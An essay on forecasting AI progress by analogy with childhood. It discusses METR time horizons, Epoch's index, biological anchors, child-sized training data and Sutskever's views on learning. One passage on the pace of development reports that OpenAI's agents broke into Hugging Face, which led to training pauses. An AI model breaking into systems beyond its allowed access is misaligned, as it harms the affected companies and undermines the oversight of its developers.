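METR has a measure of pace that doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a schoolchild. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it. The researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and gave the same tasks to models. For each model they fitted a curve relating its chance of success to the time a person needs:

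P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record of these measurements, warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much faster. It also doesn't mean that the model gets every two-hour task right half the time. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from professionals with about five years' experience who are new to the project, so someone who already knows the code would finish a "two-hour task" sooner.

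In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons on a larger set of 228 tasks. The table gives the new estimates for selected models, along with METR's older estimates for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
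| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |

Since 2019, the horizon has doubled about every 196 days. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and every 89 days since 2024. At the 2019 rate it grows about 3.6 times a year, and at the 2024 rate about 17 times, so a forecaster who extrapolates has to say which period they're using.

These numbers are the best evidence for the grade scale. From GPT-2 to GPT-3 the horizon grew 4.5 times, and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 about 23 times. At the assumed ages of 4, 8 and 17, that is 1.8 and 2.0 school years per doubling, which is remarkably even for labels based on impressions. Three models and a figure rounded to two seconds don't prove much, but the labels may have tracked something real.

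Opus 4.5's horizon is about ninety times GPT-4's, or six and a half doublings. At two years of age per doubling, AI had therefore gone from 17 to 30 by November 2025. On this measure, it had very nearly completed another jump the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in under three years, two years before Aschenbrenner's deadline, so the ratio held up well as a forecast. But the age attached to it was of no use to an employer, because Opus 4.5 had even odds of finishing a task that takes a professional five hours, while human thirty-year-olds hold jobs in which projects last for months.

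### How far to trust the doubling times

METR's figures are much better than impressions, but they are less exact than they look. When METR revised its tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because the estimated horizon fell 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose 55% for GPT-5, though neither model had changed. Only 5 of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest relied on estimates. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's horizon ran from 170 to 729 minutes.

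In March 2026 METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models. In a note on modelling assumptions that month, METR put the reduction at up to 20%. That is a small change relative to the trend, because horizons that double every 89 days recover a 20% loss in about a month. A bigger problem came in May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

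The time horizon also depends heavily on the required reliability. In METR's figures of February 2026, before the correction, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of fourteen and a half hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour. An employer who can check every result and discard the failures may care about the 50% horizon, but one who can't will care about the 80% horizon, or about a 99% horizon, which METR says it would need many more tasks to measure. METR expects the trend at higher reliability to be similar, since the 50% and 80% trends are similar to each other.

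The tasks are also mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with instructions complete enough for a program to score the result. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other areas, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. METR found similar exponential trends there, but the time horizons themselves were very different, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude. The measured rate of improvement is therefore a better guide to other kinds of work than the measured time horizons are.

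METR tried to get past these limits in its update of November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. Models lag behind on work that calls for judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

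They are also improving at this work. According to the same account, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". But two verbal ratings aren't enough to calculate a doubling time, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### The capabilities index

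Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the o1 series, the top score has risen at a steady 14 points a year. Non-reasoning models gained 6 points a year.

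Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so the 14 points are about two-thirds of the gap between those two models.

The straight line on Epoch's index and the doubling on METR's measure are consistent. When Epoch AI tests several measures for acceleration, it takes the logarithm of METR's horizons, because the logarithm of anything that doubles steadily is a straight line. Whether AI progress is exponential therefore depends on the unit. It is more useful to ask whether progress has sped up, and both measures show that it did around 2024.

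Whether progress sped up again in late 2025 is harder to say. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, is based on unusually deep access to one company. Its main figure, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall estimate of the speedup at the company is also about twofold, with a wider range of 1.3 to 3, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR attributes most of the increase to AI helping with the research.

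Outsiders can't fully check this result. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The result also depends on models the public hasn't seen. The commentator thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that one can argue from released models alone that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. They probably do for Anthropic, if the scores are sound, but the scores cover only one company over one year.

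### How these curves compare with a child's

A typical boy weighs about 3.5 kilograms at birth and doubles that in five months. He reaches 14 kilograms at about three, 28 at about nine and 56 at about fifteen, so his doubling time lengthens from five months to six years before he stops doubling. The doubling time of METR's time horizon has shortened, from about seven months over the whole record to three or four months in recent years.

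Weight doesn't measure ability, and METR timed only adults, so its scale doesn't cover children. But scores on children's tests follow a curve similar to weight's. A year makes an enormous difference at three, a noticeable one at ten and very little at twenty-five.

Teenagers grow faster for a year or two and stop soon afterwards, because the hormones that drive the growth spurt also close the growth plates in their bones. Nobody has identified a comparable mechanism in AI, so the comparison gives little reason to think the 2024 acceleration means progress will soon end. The most likely cause of that acceleration is reasoning models, which don't prevent further improvement as closed growth plates do.

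Progress could still follow an S-curve, which flattens later. METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing, and it notes that the early part of an S-curve looks exponential anyway. Fitting an S-curve to that early part alone can give very different ceilings after tiny changes in the data. Doctors can estimate a six-year-old's adult height because millions of other children have already finished growing, but forecasters have no finished AIs to use for comparison.

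### What sets the pace

Biology mostly sets the pace of a child's development. Poor food or illness can slow growth, and good teaching can speed up learning somewhat, but a child whose parents spend four times as much will not grow up four times as fast.

The pace of AI development depends on how much money companies raise, how many chips they can buy and power, how quickly researchers improve the algorithms, and what managers decide to train. *Situational Awareness* estimates that training compute grows roughly threefold a year and that better algorithms add a similar gain. Aschenbrenner notes that compute was growing almost five times as fast as Moore's law, the historical trend in chip performance. The growth beyond that trend came mainly from investment.

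That investment has continued. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic's quarterly figure amounts to about $40 billion a year, which fourfold growth would turn into $640 billion in two years and about $2.6 trillion in three. Spending can't grow that fast for long, and a slowdown caused by a shortage of money would have nothing to do with maturity.

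Some forecasters have predicted a slowdown for technical reasons. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable fraction of compute spending and companies could no longer increase it so quickly from a small base. The November accounts show no sign of a slowdown yet, though the forecast has another year to run. This is at least the right kind of argument, because it identifies a cause of the present speed and explains why that cause should weaken.

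People can also slow AI development on purpose, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on reinforcement learning meant for deployment. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its September post "Path to Astra". Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after further incidents, and Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

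Companies can evidently stop a training run within days, which no parent can do with puberty. The effect on the trend is harder to see, because even a two-week halt to all progress would have set the trend back by only a tenth to a sixth of a doubling at the recent rates. By mid-November Epoch was already testing a GPT-6.2 Astra. Amodei has since called for a voluntary slowdown by all the leading labs. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed. A coordinated slowdown could slow progress far more than a two-week pause, but whether it happens depends on those people's decisions.

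### The work of an AI researcher by 2027

Aschenbrenner's central claim in 2024 was that models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027. If he meant the end of 2027, about thirteen months remain as of the beginning of December 2026.

Progress towards the engineer's half has been fast. *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* (Hindustan Times) describes an experiment in which an engineer asked Claude Fable 5.2 for a prototype operating system. Anthropic says the model coordinated more than 1,000 copies of itself as subagents for eight days, and that the result boots on a laptop. Anthropic chose this demonstration of its own product because it worked. Still, it is close to what Aschenbrenner described, a model that goes away and completes a big project, and GPT-4 could not do this.

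METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a more controlled test. METR randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and a person worked alongside the model throughout, so the result shows that Fable 5 is a better assistant, not that it can replace the person.

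OpenAI claims a milestone between the two. On 6 September 2026 it said, in a post titled "Research acceleration", that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Like "PhD-level", "intern" compares the system to a stage in a human career, but it is more useful because OpenAI defines it, so an outside group could give the system tasks of that length and count the interventions.

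Under that definition, someone else still chooses the problem and breaks it into well-defined parts, and choosing well is a large part of what separates a researcher from an assistant. METR's results on evaluation design point to the same gap, as does Epoch's trial of six models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index.

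OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028, slightly after Aschenbrenner's date, and the company has a strong incentive to sound optimistic. thezvi is more bullish and says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-directed AI research less than a year away. On the evidence so far, the engineering half of the claim will probably come true by the end of 2027, at least for tasks with a clear test of success. The research half looks more likely to be late than early, though if it is only a few months late, it would still be one of the better technology forecasts of 2024.

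## Do the computing and data of a human childhood predict what a machine needs?

Besides the pace of childhood, forecasters can use how much computation a child's brain does, and how much experience it takes in, on the way to adulthood. If a machine needs about as much of each, human-level AI should arrive roughly when developers can afford that much. This version of the analogy compares one training run with one childhood, and its numerical predictions can be tested against later models.

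### The lifetime anchor

The best-known version is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. TAI, or transformative AI, is AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six quantities from biology to estimate how many FLOP (single arithmetic operations) it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She then estimated when a developer could afford to do so.

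One of the six, the lifetime anchor, is a childhood. Cotra assumes that a human brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Stopping the count at age eighteen would only reduce this to about 6 × 10²³. The speed of the brain is far less certain than the length of a childhood. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, recalls that the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated it at 10¹³ operations per second in 1988, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2001. At those speeds, the same 32 years would total 10²² or 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

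Cotra didn't think 10²⁴ would be enough, partly because models already needed far more data than people. Someone reading GPT-3's 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) at a normal speed would need about a hundred of her 32-year lifetimes, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, had trained on 10,000 lifetimes of experience. A machine that needs a bigger network than the brain also needs more computing for each second of experience, and more experience in total. Cotra also compared human technology with nature. Our products were typically 1,000 to 100,000 times worse on manufacturing cost but only 10 to 1,000 times worse on energy use, and she considered a lifetime of learning to be more like manufacturing. Finally, babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, objects, language and physics.

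She settled on a factor of a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily", which gives a median of 10²⁷ FLOP with a long tail of higher values. She then ruled out everything below the 10²³ FLOP used to train AlphaStar. She also gave less weight to values from there up to 10²⁷, because companies could already have afforded many of those training runs and would have done them if they led to transformative AI. These changes raised the median to about 10²⁸, according to a summary by Epoch AI.

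Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5%. She thought it could be right if a model much smaller than the brain were enough and could learn from very short tasks, or if researchers quickly found a way to train models on far less data, but she considered both unlikely. Her 5% is arguably too low. If someone spread 85% of their confidence evenly over every order of magnitude between the largest models of 2020 and her highest anchor, each would get about 5%, and the region around the lifetime anchor would get perhaps 25%.

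The estimate depends heavily on when childhood is taken to begin. If the expectations a baby is born with count as learning, the total should include the evolution that produced them. For this anchor, the highest, Cotra estimated the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons at 10⁴¹ FLOP, seventeen orders of magnitude more than one lifetime. She gave it a weight of 10%. She gave 65% to estimates that use the speed of the brain but derive the amount of training from the behaviour of existing neural networks. The report's headline forecast, which Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives as a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052, therefore depends very little on childhood.

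### Larger models and the childhood figure

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is near the middle of Aschenbrenner's range and twenty times the unadjusted childhood figure of 10²⁴. Google's PaLM had already passed the childhood figure in 2022, with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch's count. If a childhood's worth of computing were enough, GPT-4 should have been able to do the work of an adult at peak productivity. It couldn't, so 10²⁴ FLOP was not enough with the methods developers were using.

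By Kurzweil's higher estimate of the brain's speed, GPT-4's training only just matched the computing of a childhood. Epoch estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released about two years later in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 25 times the childhood total based on Kurzweil's estimate.

These results don't rule out that 10²⁴ FLOP might be enough for a machine with a better learning method, as it is for people if the brain estimate is right. The results also don't test Cotra's adjusted figure, which is a thousand to ten thousand times higher and assumes 2020 methods. To test that figure, we have to convert today's computing into its 2020 equivalent.

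Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, gives growth rates from Epoch's data. The computing used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 3.6 a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of it 3.0 times as useful each year. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. As a rough estimate, six years of growth brings that to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or the equivalent of about 5 × 10²⁹ with the better algorithms included. At these rates, developers passed Cotra's median of 10²⁸ in late 2024. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by only about 30% a year, which would put the current equivalent at 3 × 10²⁷, a little short of that median.

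Nothing like a second Industrial Revolution has happened so far. That counts against the lifetime anchor, but less than GPT-4 counts against the unadjusted figure, because Cotra gave 10²⁸ FLOP only about an even chance of being enough if this was the right anchor, and a technology can take years to change the economy after it works.

The slow estimate of algorithmic progress also explains most of the full forecast's error. Cotra had based it mainly on one paper about image classifiers, and she wrote that she had spent less time on it than on the other main parts of the model. Alexander reports that effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, whereas Cotra's model implied about 3.6 times. When John Crox put Epoch's rates into a later version of the model, it forecast human-level AI around 2030. The choice of anchors mattered much less, since keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized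 network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days, hardly changes the result. The forecast therefore depended mostly on how fast researchers would improve their methods, which nobody could have learned by studying children.

### The wattage objection

Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, thought the whole approach was a mistake. In a 2021 essay written as an imaginary dialogue with people who have made such forecasts, he points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, and that nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy in completely different ways, so the comparison is useless. He argues that they also use computation in completely different ways, and that knowing less about those differences doesn't make the comparison any more useful.

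Yudkowsky's main example is Moravec, who predicted that supercomputers would match the brain by about 2010 and that strong AI would follow. By Yudkowsky's account, the hardware arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. How much computing a mind requires depends on how much its builders know, and Moravec had no way of estimating how fast that knowledge would grow.

Yudkowsky also thinks one can predict the direction of the error. Someone who knew nothing about designing minds could in principle rerun evolution, which would take perhaps 10⁴³ operations. He estimates that modern training methods have already cut that requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and that further discoveries should bring it closer to the computation of a single brain. He considers both evolution and the brain bad anchors, but thinks tracking how the requirement moves between them is better than relying on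 either.

Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, answered sceptics of the method shortly before Yudkowsky's essay came out, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He accepts most of the weaknesses critics have found, but argues that if a very large, brute-force training run would work, the date when someone can afford it is a soft upper limit, because researchers may well find a cheaper route first. This is a reasonable use of the anchors that require the most compute, but it doesn't help the lifetime anchor, which requires the least of the six and doesn't set an upper limit.

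Yudkowsky expected the next big efficiency gains to come from new ways of building AI rather than from continuing with existing ones. Alexander finds that no such change had occurred by 2026. Yudkowsky also suspected that the exact GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3. Developers have since changed the design and training too much to test this cleanly, but larger training runs kept producing gains for much longer than he suggested. He was right, though, to expect AI well before the 2050s.

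I think the wattage comparison is only half right, because computation has a demonstrated connection to ability that wattage lacks. When developers train a network of a given design with more computing and more data, its prediction errors fall in a regular way, so computing is a sensible thing to measure. But those regularities describe artificial networks, and nobody has found the equivalent curve for brains. Without it, we can't say how many FLOP a network needs to learn what a brain learns with 10²⁴.

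### A hundred million words

A child hears roughly 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens. A token is usually about three-quarters of an English word, so that is about 11 trillion words, or about 110,000 times as many as the child hears.

This way of counting also changes Cotra's figure for GPT-3. GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens are about 225 billion words, or 2,250 childhoods of listening, rather than the hundred lifetimes she gives. She imagined someone reading every second for 32 years, but real children hear no words most of the time.

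People often cite such ratios to measure sample efficiency, which is how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. The comparison is fair only if both learners end up with the same skill, and Llama 3 also learned several programming languages, a lot of medicine and law, and far more history than any thirteen-year-old knows.

*When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues, 2021) compared models trained on one million to 30 billion words. Models needed only 10 to 100 million words to learn most of the features of grammar and meaning tested, so a model may need about as many words as a child to learn grammar. They needed far more to learn commonsense knowledge, such as what generally happens when someone drops a glass, and the skills for typical language-understanding tasks.

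### What a four-year-old sees

Children don't learn about dropped glasses mainly from words. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this point in 2024 to reverse the comparison. He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and that some two million optic nerve fibres carry about 10 bytes each per second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

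A large language model of the time had trained on about 10¹³ tokens, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. By this count, the child had received about fifty times as much data. LeCun concluded that text alone will not lead to human-level intelligence and machines need to learn from sensory input such as video.

How much more data a child receives than a language model depends heavily on the assumed rate per fibre. In later talks LeCun used one byte per second, which reduces the child's total to about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly the amount of text used to train the largest language models at the time.

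A bigger problem is that a learner gets less from a byte of vision than from a byte of text. At 10 bytes per fibre per second, a child who looks at a wall for a minute receives about 1.2 billion bytes and learns almost nothing new from most of them. Text is much denser because people have already picked out what they thought was worth recording. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2025) estimates that human thought and behaviour run at only about 10 bits per second. At that rate, 16,000 hours comes to 72 megabytes. The total for the same four years therefore ranges from 72 megabytes to a million gigabytes, depending on where one measures.

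Children who are blind from birth are also a problem for the visual estimate, because they miss nearly all the data LeCun counts and still learn to talk and reason. A child can therefore do without most of that data. This doesn't show that language alone is enough, since blind children also learn from touch, hearing and their own movements.

Video is also plentiful. People upload about 500 hours of it to YouTube every minute, so about half an hour of uploads contains as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake. If machines lacked only more visual data, developers could have fixed the problem long ago. LeCun agrees that the method matters, and works on systems that predict abstract features of a scene instead of every pixel.

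### Training on a child's worth of text

The BabyLM challenge, held every year since 2023, tests what models can learn from a child-sized amount of language. Entrants may use at most 100 million words in the main track and 10 million in a smaller one. The organisers supply a mixture that includes speech to children, other dialogue, film subtitles, children's books and simple encyclopedia articles. They score the models on several kinds of language understanding and on grammar, for instance by checking whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one.

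In the first year, a modified version of the BERT language model won the main track. Its designers, Charpentier and Samuel, added learned weights that set how much each layer uses the output of each earlier layer. The organisers reported that the winning entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words, though only on these tests. Many teams tried the more childlike approach of starting with simple material and moving on to harder text, much as the Manila Bulletin columnist recommends, but most gained little or nothing.

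Charpentier and Samuel won again in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which learns to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Trained on 100 million words, it chose the grammatical sentence about 86% of the time. On a test of basic knowledge about physical and social situations, it scored only about 58%, and guessing would score 50%. Entrants could also train on images with text, but none of those entries beat the organisers' baselines, so simply adding pictures didn't close the gap.

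That year's results also revealed a weakness in the rules. Scores rose strongly with the computing an entrant used, and models could go over the same text as often as their designers liked, whereas a child doesn't hear every conversation hundreds of times. In 2025 the organisers therefore limited entrants to ten passes over their training text. They also added an interactive track, in which a model could learn from a larger model's feedback. The best entries in the main and interactive tracks beat those of earlier years, mostly through new training objectives and network designs, and more computing no longer guaranteed a better score. The larger model had learned from far more than 100 million words, however, so the smaller one indirectly got some of the benefit of that extra data. The 2026 challenge kept both word limits and added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese.

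Entrants got better scores from the same number of words by changing the learning method, which is good evidence that the method accounts for part of the gap. The results also weaken the claim that a learner needs inborn knowledge of grammar, because the networks start from random weights. But the tests of everyday knowledge suggest that 100 million words of text leave out much of what a child knows by the time they have heard that many.

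### One child's head camera

In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on some of what one child saw as well as heard. They used 61 hours of video from a camera the child wore at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the child's waking hours. The video contained 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances.

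The model had one network for images and another for words. Training made the representations of a frame and an utterance more similar if they occurred at the same time, and less similar if they didn't. Nothing in the training specified which object a word referred to, or that words refer to objects at all. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the child's recordings, the trained model picked the right picture 62% of the time. Guessing would give 25%, and a version trained on frames with shuffled utterances did little better. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet, got about 67% on the same test.

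The study shows that a general learning method can learn to match some words to things from a small part of one child's experience, without built-in assumptions about how words work. This is evidence against the view that such assumptions are indispensable, but it doesn't show that the model learns as well as a child. The test covered only 22 kinds of object, and accuracy fell to about 35% on pictures of objects against plain backgrounds, which the model hadn't seen in training. The model also read transcripts, so it didn't have to pick out words from speech. However, the method alone may not explain the model's weaknesses, because the child had about a hundred times as much experience.

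The BabyView project (Long and colleagues, 2024) collected 493 hours of video from children between six months and five years old. Models improved with more of this video, but still did worse than models trained on datasets that researchers had selected for training, especially at vision.

Estimates of how much visual experience a machine needs vary enormously. In 2021, Emin Orhan, who also worked on the head-camera recordings, extrapolated from the methods of the time and concluded that they would need a million years or more of humanlike visual experience to recognise objects as well as people do. Two years later, he increased the model size and image resolution along with the amount of video, and his new estimate was about 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years. Both figures are extrapolations, since nobody had trained a model at that scale. But the drop from a million years to 2.3 suggests that the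 first figure depended more on the learning set-up than on any fixed amount of experience that vision requires.

Inborn structure could still account for much of what remains. Ilya Sutskever thinks evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so quickly, but not why they learn to program so well. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, far less than the weights of a large model, and most of it has nothing to do with learning, so it can't contain a large store of facts. But it could easily contain the instructions for a very good learning method, in which case the inborn structure would be the learning method.

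## Does a model learn from experience as a child or teenager does?

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, suspects that people learn faster than machines because they have a better learning method. He made this case in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. If he is right, a model's test scores are less informative than they look, and a forecaster would also need to know how quickly the model can learn something new.

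He starts with the puzzle that models do very well on difficult tests but affect the economy much less than one would expect from their scores. For example, someone asks a model to fix a bug, and it introduces a second one. When told about the second bug, it apologises and brings back the first.

### Two students and a learner driver

Part of Sutskever's explanation is how companies choose what a model practises. In pre-training they use nearly all the data they can get, so they hardly need to choose. For reinforcement learning they have to build each set of tasks, and he suspects they base these on the tests they want the model to do well on. He thinks this is harmful mainly because skill at those tasks carries over poorly to other work.

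Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves every available problem and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel agree that the second student will probably have the better career. Sutskever says models are like the first student, but more extreme, because developers collect every competition problem ever set and then generate more.

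Patel asked what the 100-hour student had been doing beforehand, since that might be the equivalent of pre-training. Sutskever replied that such students just have "it", which explains little. Patel then offered two human counterparts to pre-training: the first 13 to 18 years of life, and the billions of years of evolution before them. Sutskever saw some likeness to both but considered the differences too large. He said a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of the data a model has and knows far less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes that models make. He doesn't think pre-training has a human analogue. If he's right, forecasters can't treat pre-training as a model's childhood and expect adult capabilities to follow.

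Sutskever's other example is a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. The learner can tell right away how badly it's going and adjusts, without anyone grading each turn of the wheel. Sutskever compares this sense to a value function, which estimates partway through a task how well things are going. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows before the game ends that something went wrong. In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it gets a grade, and that one grade is then used to adjust every step. Sutskever expects value functions to speed up training, but he thinks the more basic problem is that models generalise much worse than people.

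Driving is a weak example, as he partly concedes. The teenager has inherited excellent vision and has watched other people drive for years. After ten hours of practice, a teenager can handle a car but not drive it well. Many American states require about fifty hours of supervised practice, and new drivers still crash far more often than experienced ones. Mathematics and programming are better examples, because inherited abilities explain much less of how people learn them.

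Sutskever's two students illustrate his claim but aren't evidence for it. He also declined to describe the learning principle he has in mind, and his company depends on investors believing that one exists. His complaint about bugs is dated, since models now finish much longer programming projects than they did in 2025. That progress doesn't refute his claim, because the 10,000-hour student also gets better at programming by practicing it more.

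### Ability that arrives after release

Sutskever thinks the term "artificial general intelligence" has misled people into expecting a finished mind that can already do every job. No human can do that; people have a foundation of skills, lack a huge amount of knowledge, and learn the rest as they go. He would therefore release something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who doesn't know very much and goes off to become a programmer or a doctor. The release would include a period of trial and error.

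Developers currently build in most of a model's ability before release, so tests on release day are a reasonable guide to what it will do for its users. Sutskever's learner might do worse on the same tests but be far more useful a year later. Forecasting its abilities requires estimating when someone will build it, which he guessed was 5 to 20 years away, and how long it would take to learn each job.

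That time depends partly on how soon the learner finds out whether it did something right. Suppose it needs 200 rounds of trial and feedback to become competent at any job. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Job | Time for one round of feedback | One learner, 200 rounds | 100 copies pooling what they learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software that has automatic tests | 10 minutes | 33 hours | 20 minutes |
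| Selling to businesses | 1 day | about 7 months | 2 days |
| Adjusting a long-term medicine | 1 month | about 17 years | 2 months |
| Growing a new crop | 1 year | 200 years | 2 years |

The same learner would master software repair in a weekend but need two centuries to master farming. Thinking faster wouldn't speed up learning to farm, because each harvest still takes a year. Running many copies helps a great deal, but the last column is optimistic because its figures depend on a hundred farms trying a hundred useful things at once, and often nobody knows what to try next until this year's harvest is in. A machine would also learn from books and neighbours, as real farmers do.

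Sutskever says only that very rapid economic growth is possible and that its speed is hard to predict, because the world is big and its parts move at different speeds. In his picture, AI would reach the level of a capable adult at different times in different occupations.

### Childhood as a protected time to experiment

Sutskever's learner starts work at fifteen. Gopnik is more interested in the years before that, which she regards as a protected time for exploring.

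Exploration sacrifices something now for a later benefit, so it suits a learner with a long future and someone else to absorb the losses. Someone with one evening in a town should eat at the restaurant they already know is good, while someone who has just moved there should try several, even if a few dinners are bad. Children have a long future, and adults feed them, protect them and clean up after their experiments. In PsychTalks' *Do we ever stop being curious?* (2026), Gopnik discusses why play and risk matter so much in childhood, and describes caregiving as a form of intelligence in its own right.

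The brain seems to show the same trade-off. According to Popular Science's *We should build a baby-brained artificial intelligence*, a 2018 profile of Gopnik, a developed prefrontal cortex helps adults plan and control their impulses, but there's evidence that it also makes surprising ideas harder to learn. Some of the early flexibility returns in adolescence, when the protection of childhood is mostly gone.

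In the Association for Psychological Science's *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, Gopnik gives an example of what young children do with this freedom. A four-year-old in Berkeley wondered why there was a clock high up on the campus bell tower. A few minutes later he suggested that people had put it there so that children couldn't reach it and break it. GPT-3, asked the same question, answered that the clock was there to tell the time. Gopnik thinks children can do this because they build theories of how the world works and run experiments to find out more.

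Children also choose their own experiments, whereas a large language model practises what its developers set. Laura Schulz, a developmental psychologist quoted by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences, gives the example of a toddler putting clothespins on a cat without being told to.

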